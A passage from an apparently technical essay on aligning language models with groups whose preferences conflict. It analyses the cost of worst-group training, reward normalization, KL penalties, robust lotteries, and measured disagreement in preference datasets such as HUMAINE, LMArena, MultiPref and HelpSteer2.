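The loss disappears when $s = p/(1-p)$, which is 4 here. The minority is then a quarter of the majority's size but cares four times as much, so the two groups' total stakes are equal. The result for equal groups therefore extends to groups of different sizes whose total stakes are equal. The users of the college-advice chatbot that leaves out the Pell Grant may come close to this balance.

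The loss grows on either side of that point, for different reasons. When the minority cares little, worst-group training gives it most of the contested prompts, because it takes many small gains to match the majority's few large ones. The majority then loses more on each of those prompts than the minority gains. When the minority cares a great deal, average training already favors it, and the majority becomes the worst-off group. Worst-group training then shifts contested prompts to the majority, away from the people who care most about them. This may seem perverse to a reader who expected it to favor minorities with strong preferences, and the result depends on an assumption about where each group's scale begins.

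Stakes can also vary between contested prompts. Suppose half of the contested prompts concern religion and half concern money. The majority's stakes are 1.6 on religion and 0.4 on money, and the minority's are the reverse. If a model gives the majority's preferred response on religion and the minority's on money, each group's satisfaction averages 0.8 per contested prompt. With an 80% majority, no model can achieve a higher population average, so worst-group training does not lower average satisfaction, even though the groups want opposite responses to every contested prompt. This trade is possible because the worst-group objective averages each group's satisfaction over prompts before taking the minimum. A rule that protected the worst-off group on each prompt separately would not allow it.

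Pooled training handles high stakes badly, as the Pell Grant example showed, and *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the resulting harm has no upper limit. In the paper's example, 70% of people prefer one option by a reward difference of 1, and 30% prefer the other. The majority outvotes the minority however strongly the minority feels, because even a person with a very strong preference can at most choose the same option every time.

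Their explanation is that pooled fitting weights people by how variable their choices are. When the differences between responses follow a normal distribution and rewards are linear in those differences, the fitted reward is proportional to a mean of individual preferences, weighted by the variance of each person's choices. People who always choose the same way get a weight close to zero. In the model here, with $p=0.7$ and $s=3$, average satisfaction per contested prompt is 0.70 under pooled training, 0.75 under worst-group training and 0.90 under true average training. Worst-group training therefore beats pooled training on average satisfaction but falls well short of the best average.

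### Which group is worst off?

All these results assume that the two groups' scores share a zero point. Suppose instead that the minority's scores are lower by $b$ for every response to every prompt, with equal stakes and no compromise response. Its satisfaction is now $1-cq-b$, and equalizing the groups requires

$$q = \frac12 - \frac{b}{2c}$$

as long as $b$ is smaller than $c$. The loss rises from $(p-\tfrac12)c$ to $(p-\tfrac12)(c+b)$. Once $b \ge c$, the minority scores lower even if it gets its way on every contested prompt. Worst-group training then gives it all of them, and the loss is $(2p-1)c$, twice the original figure.

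This problem is worse when conflict is rare. If one prompt in ten is contested, subtracting 0.1 from the minority's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to make worst-group training favor the minority on every contested prompt. Subtracting 0.1 from the majority's scores instead makes it favor the majority on every contested prompt, so it produces the same model as average training, with no loss. Neither offset changes the model that average training produces, because subtracting a constant from one group's scores lowers the average equally for every possible model.

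Such offsets can be real. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A model can please users who want concise answers more readily than users who want highly technical ones. In their example, the majority's rewards average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.3. If this gap reflects how well the model serves each group, the maximin principle requires favoring the minority wherever the two conflict, but that policy has no justification if the gap comes from how the reward models were fitted.

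Bradley-Terry data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. They cannot separate a group's reward function $r_g$ from a shifted version of it:

$$r_g'(x,y) = r_g(x,y) + f_g(x)$$

The added quantity $f_g(x)$ can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a quantity, and proves that equivalent functions lead to the same trained model under a KL penalty. The ambiguity is therefore harmless when there is only one reward function.

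*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states that data that leave a reward function ambiguous are still good enough for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. Average training meets this condition for offsets, because $f_g(x)$ adds the same amount to the objective whatever the model does. Worst-group training does not, because the offsets help determine which group has the lowest reward. Both objectives need a common unit for the groups' rewards, but worst-group training also needs a common zero.

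At each step, the original algorithm by Chakraborty and colleagues computes every group's expected reward, selects the group with the lowest, and updates the model on that group's reward function. Two reward models that fit the data equally well can lead the algorithm to select different groups. More annotators would not help, since this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

### What normalization does

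A developer has to fix the offsets somehow. Liu and colleagues note that in practice one imposes a normalization or reads the rewards only as relative comparisons, and the worst-group objective excludes the second option. Each normalization is an answer to the question of what counts as zero for a group, and different answers protect different people. Take the 80% majority again and a minority with stakes of 2:

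| What counts as zero on each prompt | Contested prompts that go to the minority | Loss per contested prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The group's less preferred response | 33% | 0.13 |
| The midpoint between the two responses | 50% | 0.20 |
| The group's favorite response | 67% | 0.27 |

Each annotator would make the same choices under all three rows. In the top row, satisfaction is the gain over the worst response, and a group with large gains needs only a few. In the bottom row, it is the shortfall from the best response, and a group with large shortfalls needs the most protection. The earlier result that worst-group training gives an intense minority fewer contested prompts therefore holds only for the top row. In the bottom row, a minority with stakes of 9 would get 90% of the contested prompts instead of 10%.

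Common practice is closest to the middle row. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifts rewards to average zero for each prompt, which reduces their variance. If this is done separately for each group, the candidate responses determine each group's zero point. Suppose nine of ten candidates on contested prompts express the majority's view, with equal stakes of 1. Before the shift, the average reward is 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. After it, both groups start from zero, so the minority appears to gain a lot from each favorable response and the majority appears to lose a lot from each unfavorable one. Worst-group training then gives the majority's response on 90% of contested prompts. The loss is only 0.06 per contested prompt, but the minority has lost most of its protection because the model that wrote the candidates rarely expressed the minority's view.

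Measuring each group's improvement over the reference model has much the same effect, since candidates usually come from that model. The idea has a precedent in bargaining theory. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists an egalitarian rule that maximizes the smaller of two parties' gains over a disagreement value, what each party gets if bargaining fails. Such a baseline makes sense for parties who could walk away, but less sense for users whom the reference model already served badly, because the rule then takes the existing disparity as its starting point.

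Wang and colleagues normalize each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, using running estimates from training. They designed this for models that know whose preferences they are serving, and it stops easily satisfied groups from dominating the updates. In worst-group training, it would remove real differences between groups along with spurious ones. A group that the model has always served badly would have an average normalized reward of about zero, like every other group, and dividing by the standard deviation would also remove differences in stakes.

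Some normalizations rest on an assumption about people. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every group's reward function to keep all values positive, and they note that changing the constant can change which model is best. This matters mainly for their preferred objective, the geometric mean of the groups' satisfaction. The worst-group optimum stays the same if all groups share the constant, but would move if one group's constant were different. That the groups share it cannot be confirmed from the data.

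Aouad and colleagues assume an option that everyone values at zero. In their example, the minority strongly prefers that option. With stakes of 3, the majority's option gives the majority 1 and the minority −3, so worst-group training always picks the zero option. That option is also the best on average, so the loss is zero. If each group's less preferred response counted as zero instead, the loss would be 0.15 per contested prompt.

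An option that means the same to everyone, such as receiving no answer, would be a reasonable anchor, although users with other sources of advice may miss the answer less. Direct satisfaction ratings would also supply levels, but people use rating scales differently and, as the PRISM data showed, not always consistently. Reports of worst-group experiments should therefore state the normalization and ideally show whether the same group comes out worst under another one.

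### The effect of the KL penalty

So far the model could choose any mixture of responses. Actual training penalizes distance from a reference model, and this usually shrinks the loss. Suppose the reference model gives each side's response half the time on contested prompts, the majority has 80% of users with equal stakes, and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5. The majority's response has an average reward of 0.8 and the minority's 0.2. By the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, average training multiplies the odds of the majority's response by

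$$e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.5} = e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$$

so the model gives it 77% of the time instead of always. Average satisfaction per contested prompt is $0.8 \times 0.77 + 0.2 \times 0.23 \approx 0.66$. Worst-group training keeps the even split, which the reference model already has, and the average is 0.50. The loss is 0.16 per contested prompt, against 0.30 without a penalty. If every prompt is contested, the price is 24% instead of 37.5%.

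For any majority and any penalty weight, with an even reference model, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = c\,(2p-1)\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{\beta}\right)-\frac12\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss for the 80% majority is back to 0.30 per contested prompt, and at $\beta = 1$ it is 0.09. The penalty works by restraining average training. Halpern and colleagues observe that when the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can shift a large amount of probability. A 55% majority gets its response 55% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and practically always at $\beta=0.01$. The weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained model as halving $\beta$.

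Reference models are rarely even-handed, and the imbalance affects the price. If the reference model gives the majority's response on 90% of contested prompts, average training at $\beta=0.5$ raises this to 97%. Worst-group training lowers it to 55%, the point beyond which further gains to the minority don't justify the penalty. The loss is 0.25. At $\beta=1$, average training gives the majority's response on 94% of these prompts and worst-group training on 77%, and the loss falls to 0.10. Most of this reduction comes from protecting the minority less, since it gets its response less than a quarter of the time under worst-group training. A low price under a strong penalty is therefore ambiguous unless researchers also report how much the worst-off group gained.

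## When protecting the worst-off group is free, and how much it can cost at most

The formula $(p-\tfrac12)c$ gives the loss for two groups whose preferences conflict in one simple way. More general results cover any number of groups and many other patterns of conflict. Some identify conditions under which protecting the worst-off group causes no loss, and others give an upper bound on the loss when there is one.

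### An option that no group's majority rejects

The easiest case is one in which a single option does well with everybody. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, define this case for choosing among whole language models, but the definition also works for responses to a single prompt. Let $M^g_{ij}$ be the lead of option $i$ over option $j$ in group $g$, meaning the share of the group's comparisons that $i$ wins minus the share that $j$ wins. Option $i$ is a robust Condorcet winner if

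$$M^g_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and every other option } j$$

In other words, no group has a majority that prefers another option to it. The name comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who held that an option should win an election if it beats every other option head to head.

A lottery picks option $i$ with a fixed probability $\lambda_i$. Khalaf and colleagues score each lottery by its worst average lead in any group against any opponent, and call a lottery with the best score robust:

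$$\max_{\lambda}\; \min_g\, \min_j\; \sum_i \lambda_i M^g_{ij}$$

They prove that always choosing a robust Condorcet winner is a robust lottery. Every lottery ties with itself, so none can guarantee a score above zero, and a robust Condorcet winner never scores below zero. If the winner also beats each alternative outright in at least one group, no other lottery does as well.

This result holds for any group sizes. An option's lead over another in the whole population is the average of its leads in the groups, weighted by group size, so a robust Condorcet winner also trails no other option in the population. Judged by win rates, it is the best choice both for the worst-off group and on average, so the price of fairness is zero.

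Groups can disagree a good deal and still share a best response. The movie-review groups do, since neither prefers anything to a short positive review, but the grieving users do not. When groups share a best response, disagreeing about which of two mediocre responses is better does not raise the price of fairness.

Protecting the worst-off group can also be free without a robust Condorcet winner. It was free for equal groups with equal stakes, and for an 80% majority when a compromise was worth 0.9 to everyone.

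### Hedging between groups

An example from the same paper has no robust Condorcet winner. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80% to 20%. If most users speak English, model 1 beats both other models in the population as a whole, but among Spanish speakers it wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3.

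The robust lottery for this example picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 the rest. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in each group against any opponent, and no other lottery guarantees more. Model 3 gets no probability, even though it is the one model that Spanish speakers prefer to model 1. English speakers dislike it too much, and model 2 protects with a smaller loss because it beats model 3 in both groups. The drawback of this protection is that the lottery loses to model 1 by 60 to 40 in each group, and so in the population as a whole.

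A developer can also choose partial protection. Khalaf and colleagues let a share $\rho$ of the population's weight move between groups and maximize the worst result over all such shifts. At $\rho=0$ this is ordinary pooled choice, and at $\rho=1$ it protects every group fully. Moving a tenth of the weight can change a win rate by at most 10 percentage points, so a lottery designed for $\rho=0.1$ still wins at least 40% of comparisons against any opponent in the actual population. Choosing a small $\rho$ therefore lets developers cap the loss without knowing how much the groups disagree.

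### What majorities leave out

The analysis so far considers only which option people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of members get a satisfaction of 0.6 from response $x$ and 0.5 from response $y$, while the other 40% get 0 from $x$ and 1 from $y$. If people always pick the response they like better, $x$ wins by 60 to 40 in both groups and is a robust Condorcet winner. Yet each group's average satisfaction is 0.36 with $x$ and 0.70 with $y$, so both worst-group and average training on satisfaction would choose $y$.

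For the same reason, a robust lottery can leave out a good compromise. Suppose two opposed groups each get 1 from their own favorite response, 0 from the other group's favorite and 0.9 from a compromise. If people again choose consistently, each group always picks its favorite over the compromise, so the compromise gets the lowest possible score against either favorite. The robust lottery then picks each favorite half the time, which gives each group 0.5 on average, while the compromise would give both 0.9.

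If people instead choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as rewards, the compromise wins about 47% of comparisons with a group's favorite. The even lottery wins 38%, so the compromise becomes the robust choice. A win-rate guarantee for the worst-off group is therefore weak evidence of satisfaction unless people's choices are noisy enough to reveal how strong their preferences are.

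When all members within each group have the same rewards, the majority's preference in a group is shared by every member, so a robust Condorcet winner is every group's favorite. Without a KL penalty, choosing it maximizes every group's satisfaction at once, regardless of the groups' stakes or zero points.

### The largest possible loss

When no option suits everybody, one can still ask how bad the trade-off could get. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis answered this in 2011 for $n$ parties that could each reach the same maximum utility if they alone mattered:

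$$\text{price of fairness} \le 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

The limit is 11% for two parties, 44% for five and 67% for ten. Cao and colleagues derive the same formula as a special case of their own theorem and show that some conflict reaches the limit.

For two parties, such a conflict involves two options. The first is worth 1 to party A and 0.5 to party B, and the second is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. Choosing the first option with probability $t$ gives A a utility of $t$ and B a utility of $1-t/2$. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at $t=\tfrac23$, and each party then gets $\tfrac23$. The total is $\tfrac43$. Always choosing the first option gives a total of $\tfrac32$, so the price is

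$$1 - \frac{4/3}{3/2} = \frac19 \approx 11\%$$

In the basic two-group model, protecting the worst-off group caused no overall loss when the groups were equal, because any gain for one was an equal loss for the other. Here A has twice as much at stake as B, so moving from the first option to the second means A loses one unit while B gains only half a unit.

With five parties, the limit corresponds to the case where three parties want the same option and each of the other two wants an option of its own that is worthless to everyone else. The best total is 3, from satisfying the three that agree. Maximin chooses each option a third of the time, which gives every party $\tfrac13$ and a total of $\tfrac53$, or 44% less.

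The bound rests on two main assumptions. One is that the set of possible outcomes is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. A chatbot that can randomize satisfies this assumption, even if its developers restrict it to a fixed KL distance from a reference model, but a system that must give one fixed response does not. Suppose such a system's options are worth (1, 0.3), (0.31, 0.31) and (0, 1) to two parties. Maximin picks the second option, for a total of 0.62, although the first gives 1.3. This loses 52% of the highest possible total, far above the 11% limit that would hold under the bound's assumptions. If the system may mix the first and third options, the loss falls to about 10%.

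The other assumption is that efficiency means the unweighted sum of the parties' utilities. That is reasonable for airlines or firms that count equally, but average satisfaction with a chatbot weights each group by its number of users. When an 80% majority and a 20% minority disagree about everything, protecting the worst-off group lowers average satisfaction by 37.5%, so the 11% limit does not apply.

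The extension by Cao and colleagues closes this gap. They let each party $i$ have its own maximum utility $L_i$, and their maximin rule raises the smallest ratio of a party's utility to its maximum. To apply the result to a population, multiply each group's satisfaction, on a scale where every group can reach 1, by the group's share of users. The sum of these products is average satisfaction, and each group's maximum becomes its share. The ratio gives back the group's original satisfaction, so the rule is ordinary worst-group training. For two groups with a majority share of $p$, the theorem then simplifies to

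$$\text{highest possible price} = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{p}{2-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac12 \le p \le \tfrac23 \\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{1}{2p} & \text{if } p \ge \tfrac23 \end{cases}$$

The table sets this limit beside the price from the basic model when the groups want opposite responses to every prompt:

| Majority's share of users | Highest possible price | Price when every prompt is contested |
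|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 60% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

When the majority is at least two thirds, no pattern of conflict has a higher cost than complete opposition. When the majority is smaller, the highest cost comes from a lopsided conflict. With a 60% majority, the cost is highest when the minority still gets a quarter of what it could have under the majority's favorite option, but the majority gets nothing under the minority's favorite.

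With $n$ groups, the price is always below $1-1/n$, but it can get close when one group makes up nearly the whole population. This limit is 50% for two groups, 80% for five and 90% for ten. The 2011 paper also gave a looser bound for unequal maxima, which allowed prices of up to 56% for two parties.

These limits depend heavily on how many groups researchers define. Dividing the same users into ten clusters instead of two makes the limit much higher. The limits also don't account for how often groups disagree. In the basic model, when an 80% majority disagrees with the minority on one prompt in ten, the price is 3.1%, about a twelfth of the limit for groups of that size. Only data on actual preferences can show how far below the limit the price is for a given population.

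### A group that is worst off even at its own best

The bounds also hold only if every group can reach the same maximum satisfaction or the rule divides each group's satisfaction by its own maximum. Worst-group training on unadjusted scores doesn't make this correction, so the price has no useful limit when the groups' maximums differ. Suppose one model gives an 80% majority a satisfaction of 1 and the minority 0, and the only alternative gives both groups 0.01. The minority's maximum is only 0.01, but maximin still chooses the alternative because 0.01 is more than 0. Average satisfaction falls from 0.80 to 0.01, so the price is about 99% even with only two groups.

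In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) analyze this kind of situation for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as which patients need treatment. Each algorithm has an error rate for each of two groups, red and blue. One algorithm dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the error-rate pairs of algorithms that no other available algorithm dominates. A designer who minimizes the average error, the larger error or the gap will choose a point on this frontier, though the three goals may lead to different points.

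The shape of the frontier depends on the information the algorithm has about each person (its inputs). Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best algorithm. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best algorithms.

With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from the red group's best algorithm to the blue group's best, and any movement along it helps one group and hurts the other. The two groups' errors are equal at some point on the frontier, and a designer who wants to protect the worse-off group chooses that point. With skewed inputs, one group has the higher error everywhere on the frontier, so the designer chooses the algorithm that is best for that group, however much the other group loses.

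Under skewed inputs, the frontier can continue beyond that end to algorithms that raise both groups' errors but narrow the gap between them. A designer who values equality for its own sake might choose one of these algorithms, but worst-group training would not select one, because they raise the worst-off group's error. Liang and colleagues prove that with balanced inputs, no weight on fairness can justify raising both errors.

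The offset $b$, which lowers all of the minority's scores in the two-group model, creates a similar skew once $b \ge c$, and the loss from protecting the worst-off group then doubles. Yet skew alone does not cause a large loss. In one of the paper's examples, the same rule predicts outcomes for both groups, but outcomes in one group vary more around it. That group always has the higher error under the best algorithm, but this algorithm is the same for both groups, so protecting the worse-off group causes no loss. The loss becomes large when a group is always worst off and also wants something very different from the others.

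Whether a dataset is skewed is an empirical question. Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets and found that one was skewed. The other was balanced, and each group's best algorithm gave both groups equal errors. Because these findings come from samples, a small skew may be due to chance. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) shows how to estimate the frontier from limited data and test how far an algorithm is from the frontier's fairest point.

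A language model developer could run a similar check by training a model for the worst-off group alone. If that group still scores lowest under its own model, maximin would select that model, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. But reward-model scores, unlike counts of misdiagnoses, are not on a common scale, so an apparent skew between groups of chatbot users may come entirely from the choice of zero point.

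### Groups that disagree among themselves

So far we have treated each group's satisfaction as known, but developers must infer it from comparisons. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues proved how much satisfaction a group can lose as a result. Their system from the coffee experiment, which adapts to users' groups, learns from one comparison per user. The proof concerns distortion, the ratio used in that experiment, which is a group's satisfaction under its own best fixed lottery divided by the satisfaction it actually gets.

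The proof assumes satisfaction between 0 and 1 and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in satisfaction multiplied by a number $\beta$. This $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

The limit gets worse as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences. When users' observable traits carry no information about what they want, no method can guarantee a better factor in all cases, no matter how many people are surveyed.

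The result also helps to fill the gap in the theorem about robust Condorcet winners. The proof needs only that no fixed alternative beats the system's responses on average within a group, and a robust Condorcet winner meets this condition in every group at once. Each group therefore gets at least $1/D(\beta)$ of the satisfaction that its own best lottery would give it, and the same fraction limits the loss in average satisfaction:

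| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Highest distortion | Most that a robust Condorcet winner can cost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 8% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 24% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 52% |

The guarantee becomes much stronger when members of a group nearly agree. Let the residual $R_g$ be the average satisfaction that members of group $g$ would get from their personal favorites, minus what they get from the group's best shared lottery. With enough data, the group falls short of that lottery by at most

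$$\big(D(\beta)-1\big)\,R_g$$

If $\beta=4$ and a group's members would average 0.90 with their personal favorites and 0.88 with the best shared response, the residual is 0.02, so the group is guaranteed about 0.86. The general limit guarantees only 0.42.

Suppose a group splits 60–40 between two responses, and each camp gets 1 from its favorite and 0 from the other. The best shared choice gives the group 0.6, and the residual is 0.4. The sharper formula guarantees only 0.17, less than the 0.29 from the general limit, so it doesn't help a group this divided. Even a model that reached the full 0.6 would leave 40% of the group with 0.

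Part of the residual can come from the KL limit rather than from disagreement. If the reference model rarely gives a united group's favorite response, a tight limit may keep the trained model from giving it often enough. Brodkey and colleagues separate the two parts, which is useful because redefining the groups can reduce disagreement within them but cannot loosen the limit.

These are guarantees, and actual results can be much better. In a second experiment, a language model played users of different ages and backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The simulated users always chose the answer with the higher rating, a case in which the general limit gives no guarantee. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.07, compared with 1.36 when everyone received the same lottery. However, members of simulated groups tend to agree with each other more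 than members of real groups do, which favors a method that relies on such agreement.

Internal division creates a further problem for worst-group training. A divided group may score low under every model because its members disagree about which response is best. In the 60–40 example, the group's score can never exceed 0.6, while a united group could reach 1. Maximin may then treat the divided group like one with skewed inputs and greatly lower other groups' scores to raise its average slightly. That gain might go entirely to the group's larger camp.

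Splitting the group into its two camps would give each camp a reward function that fits its members, but it would also require more data. The guarantee depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so if a camp is half the size of the original group, the whole sample must include twice as many users for the same precision. If one model must still serve everyone, the split also adds another group to the conflict. Going from two groups to three raises the upper limit on the price of fairness, across all group sizes, from 50% to 67%.

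## Disagreement measured on everyday requests

With two groups, worst-group training can lower average satisfaction by almost half, but only if one group is much larger and the two want different answers to nearly every prompt. Studies of ordinary requests, such as health questions, recipes and help with writing, find far less conflict. But they measure disagreement in different ways, and some offered people answers so similar that certain conflicts could hardly appear.

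### Rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the HUMAINE project, in which 23,404 people in the US and the UK talked with two unnamed models side by side. Participants chose their own topics. Each message went to both models, and after at least three turns the participant picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers recruited 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and ranked 28 models for each group. They then measured how far, on average, a model's rank within a group was from its rank among all participants.

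A standard inequality for rankings converts these shifts into something closer to a reversal rate, namely the share of model pairs that a typical group and the whole population put in opposite order:

| Groups defined by | Average shift in rank | Model pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places | 10–21% |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places | 6–11% |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places | 5–10% |

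Two random rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places per model, so even the age groups largely agree. One exception is Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, which came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

Some of these shifts matter little because many models below the top few places were statistically indistinguishable, so a model could move several places without anyone being noticeably worse off. The statistical method pulls each group's estimates toward the overall average, which removes some chance differences but may also shrink real ones.

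A bigger complication is that groups may ask about different topics. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about programming, their rankings of models will differ even if they would judge every answer alike. Two groups may also like a model equally well overall while disagreeing about many of its answers, as long as those disagreements cancel out. Worst-group training depends on disagreement about answers, which a ranking of models shows only indirectly.

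The small effect of politics is probably partly due to what people asked about. According to a language model's classification, 71.5% of the conversations sought information, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking. A Republican and a Democrat who both ask about back pain have little reason to want different answers. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they asked which model was better overall.

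### Votes by language

LMArena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Khalaf and colleagues analyzed votes on 23 models from April to July 2025. Visitors are anonymous, so the researchers could group them only by the language of their prompts. English accounted for 26,172 votes, Polish for 4,842, Russian for 3,530 and Chinese for 2,565.

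The researchers report reversal rates of 42% to 47% for the five pairs of models that disagree most, out of 253 possible pairs. These rates don't show how much a typical pair disagrees. The paper shows the rates for the other pairs only in a chart.

| Models | Reported rate | English votes | Polish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
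| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | 45% | 64 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 127 | 30 | 14 | 19 |
| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 115 | 28 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3 30B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | 64 | 20 | 8 | 10 |

The rates also mean something unusual. Each belongs to a single pair of models instead of a whole set of comparisons, and it is the chance that two randomly drawn votes come from languages whose majorities favor different models. In the first four pairs, English-language voters favored one model and voters in all three other languages favored the other. The rate then depends only on how many of the votes are in English. For the top pair the English share is 63%, which gives

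$$2 \times 0.63 \times 0.37 \approx 47\%$$

This calculation reproduces all the published figures if Russian is grouped with English for the fifth pair, where Russian-language voters sided with English-language ones. It includes draws in which both votes are in the same language, so the result cannot exceed 50% when the languages form two camps. Counting only draws of two different languages raises the five rates to between 75% and 89%.

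The majorities come from very few votes. If 60% of Chinese-language voters share the English-language voters' preference, a sample of five votes will still have the opposite majority 32% of the time. And if two models are equally popular in every language, the majorities in all three other languages will oppose the English-language majority in one case out of eight. Anyone who searches 253 pairs for the most disputed ones should expect to find some splits like these by chance.

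The lotteries fitted to the same data are better evidence of real differences, because Khalaf and colleagues tested them on votes they had held back. Without any protection for groups, the best lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular model overall. With full protection for the worst-off language group, the lottery picks Gemini 2.5 Pro 36% of the time, DeepSeek R1 30%, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27% and Claude Opus 4 about 7%. If there were a model that no language group's majority rejected, this lottery would always pick it, so the collected votes contain no such model.

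On the held-back votes, more protection raised the win rate of the worst-served group and lowered that of the best-served groups, a loss the paper describes as modest. The paper charts these changes but doesn't state their size. The same pattern appeared when the researchers grouped HUMAINE votes by ethnicity. Protection also reduced the gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and those on the held-back votes from roughly 6 percentage points to 2. The lottery that relied on a single model had evidently fitted some chance patterns in the data.

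The protective lottery still leaves the average user worse off. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats or ties every other model in the population as a whole, but the lottery gives people a different model almost two thirds of the time. Conversely, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* finds, in simulations based on LMArena data, that a standard pooled ranking can leave out a model that a sizable group of users prefers to everything near the top.

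### Disagreement about single answers

Developers who train models need to know about disagreement over individual answers, which can only be measured when several people judge the same pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind two English-language datasets. They are a different team from the one behind Community Alignment. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five US-based annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers restored the high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

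A pair of responses counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every judgment was a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. It makes sense to treat slight preferences separately, because people repeated them so inconsistently that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left them out of its tests of models.

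The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
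| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories and agreed with one another only moderately. The refusal figures depend heavily on the prompts, since MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers.

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but the annotators did not judge the same pair twice, and someone who has a reason to prefer the longer answer might still choose differently the next time.

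Most of these causes leave room for a compromise response. One answer can suit both tastes in length or address two readings of an unclear request. Compromise is harder when the choice is between complying and refusing, although a partial answer sometimes works. Multiplying the shares shows that pairs with this choice make up about 2% of all pairs in MultiPref and 1% in HelpSteer2.

It is tempting to put these rates into the basic two-group model. Suppose that whenever annotators disagree, the dissenters all belong to the same 20% minority, and that no compromise exists. The price of fairness would then be:

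| Pairs treated as contested | Price, MultiPref | Price, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| All diverging pairs | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Comply-or-refuse pairs only | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Even the top row is well below the 37.5% figure for complete opposition, and all three rows rest on a severe assumption. Neither dataset's disagreement rate shows whether the same people dissent from one pair to the next. If different people dissent each time, the disagreement does not divide annotators into groups.

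Nor does a high rate of divergence require an evenly divided population. If 90% of people prefer the same response, four annotators will still disagree 34% of the time, because

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4 \approx 0.34$$

With three annotators the figure is 27%. The observed 39% and 24% are therefore close to what we would expect if almost every pair had a nine-to-one majority. The real data are surely more mixed, with everyone agreeing on some pairs and splitting evenly on others, but we can't distinguish these two possibilities from the rates alone.

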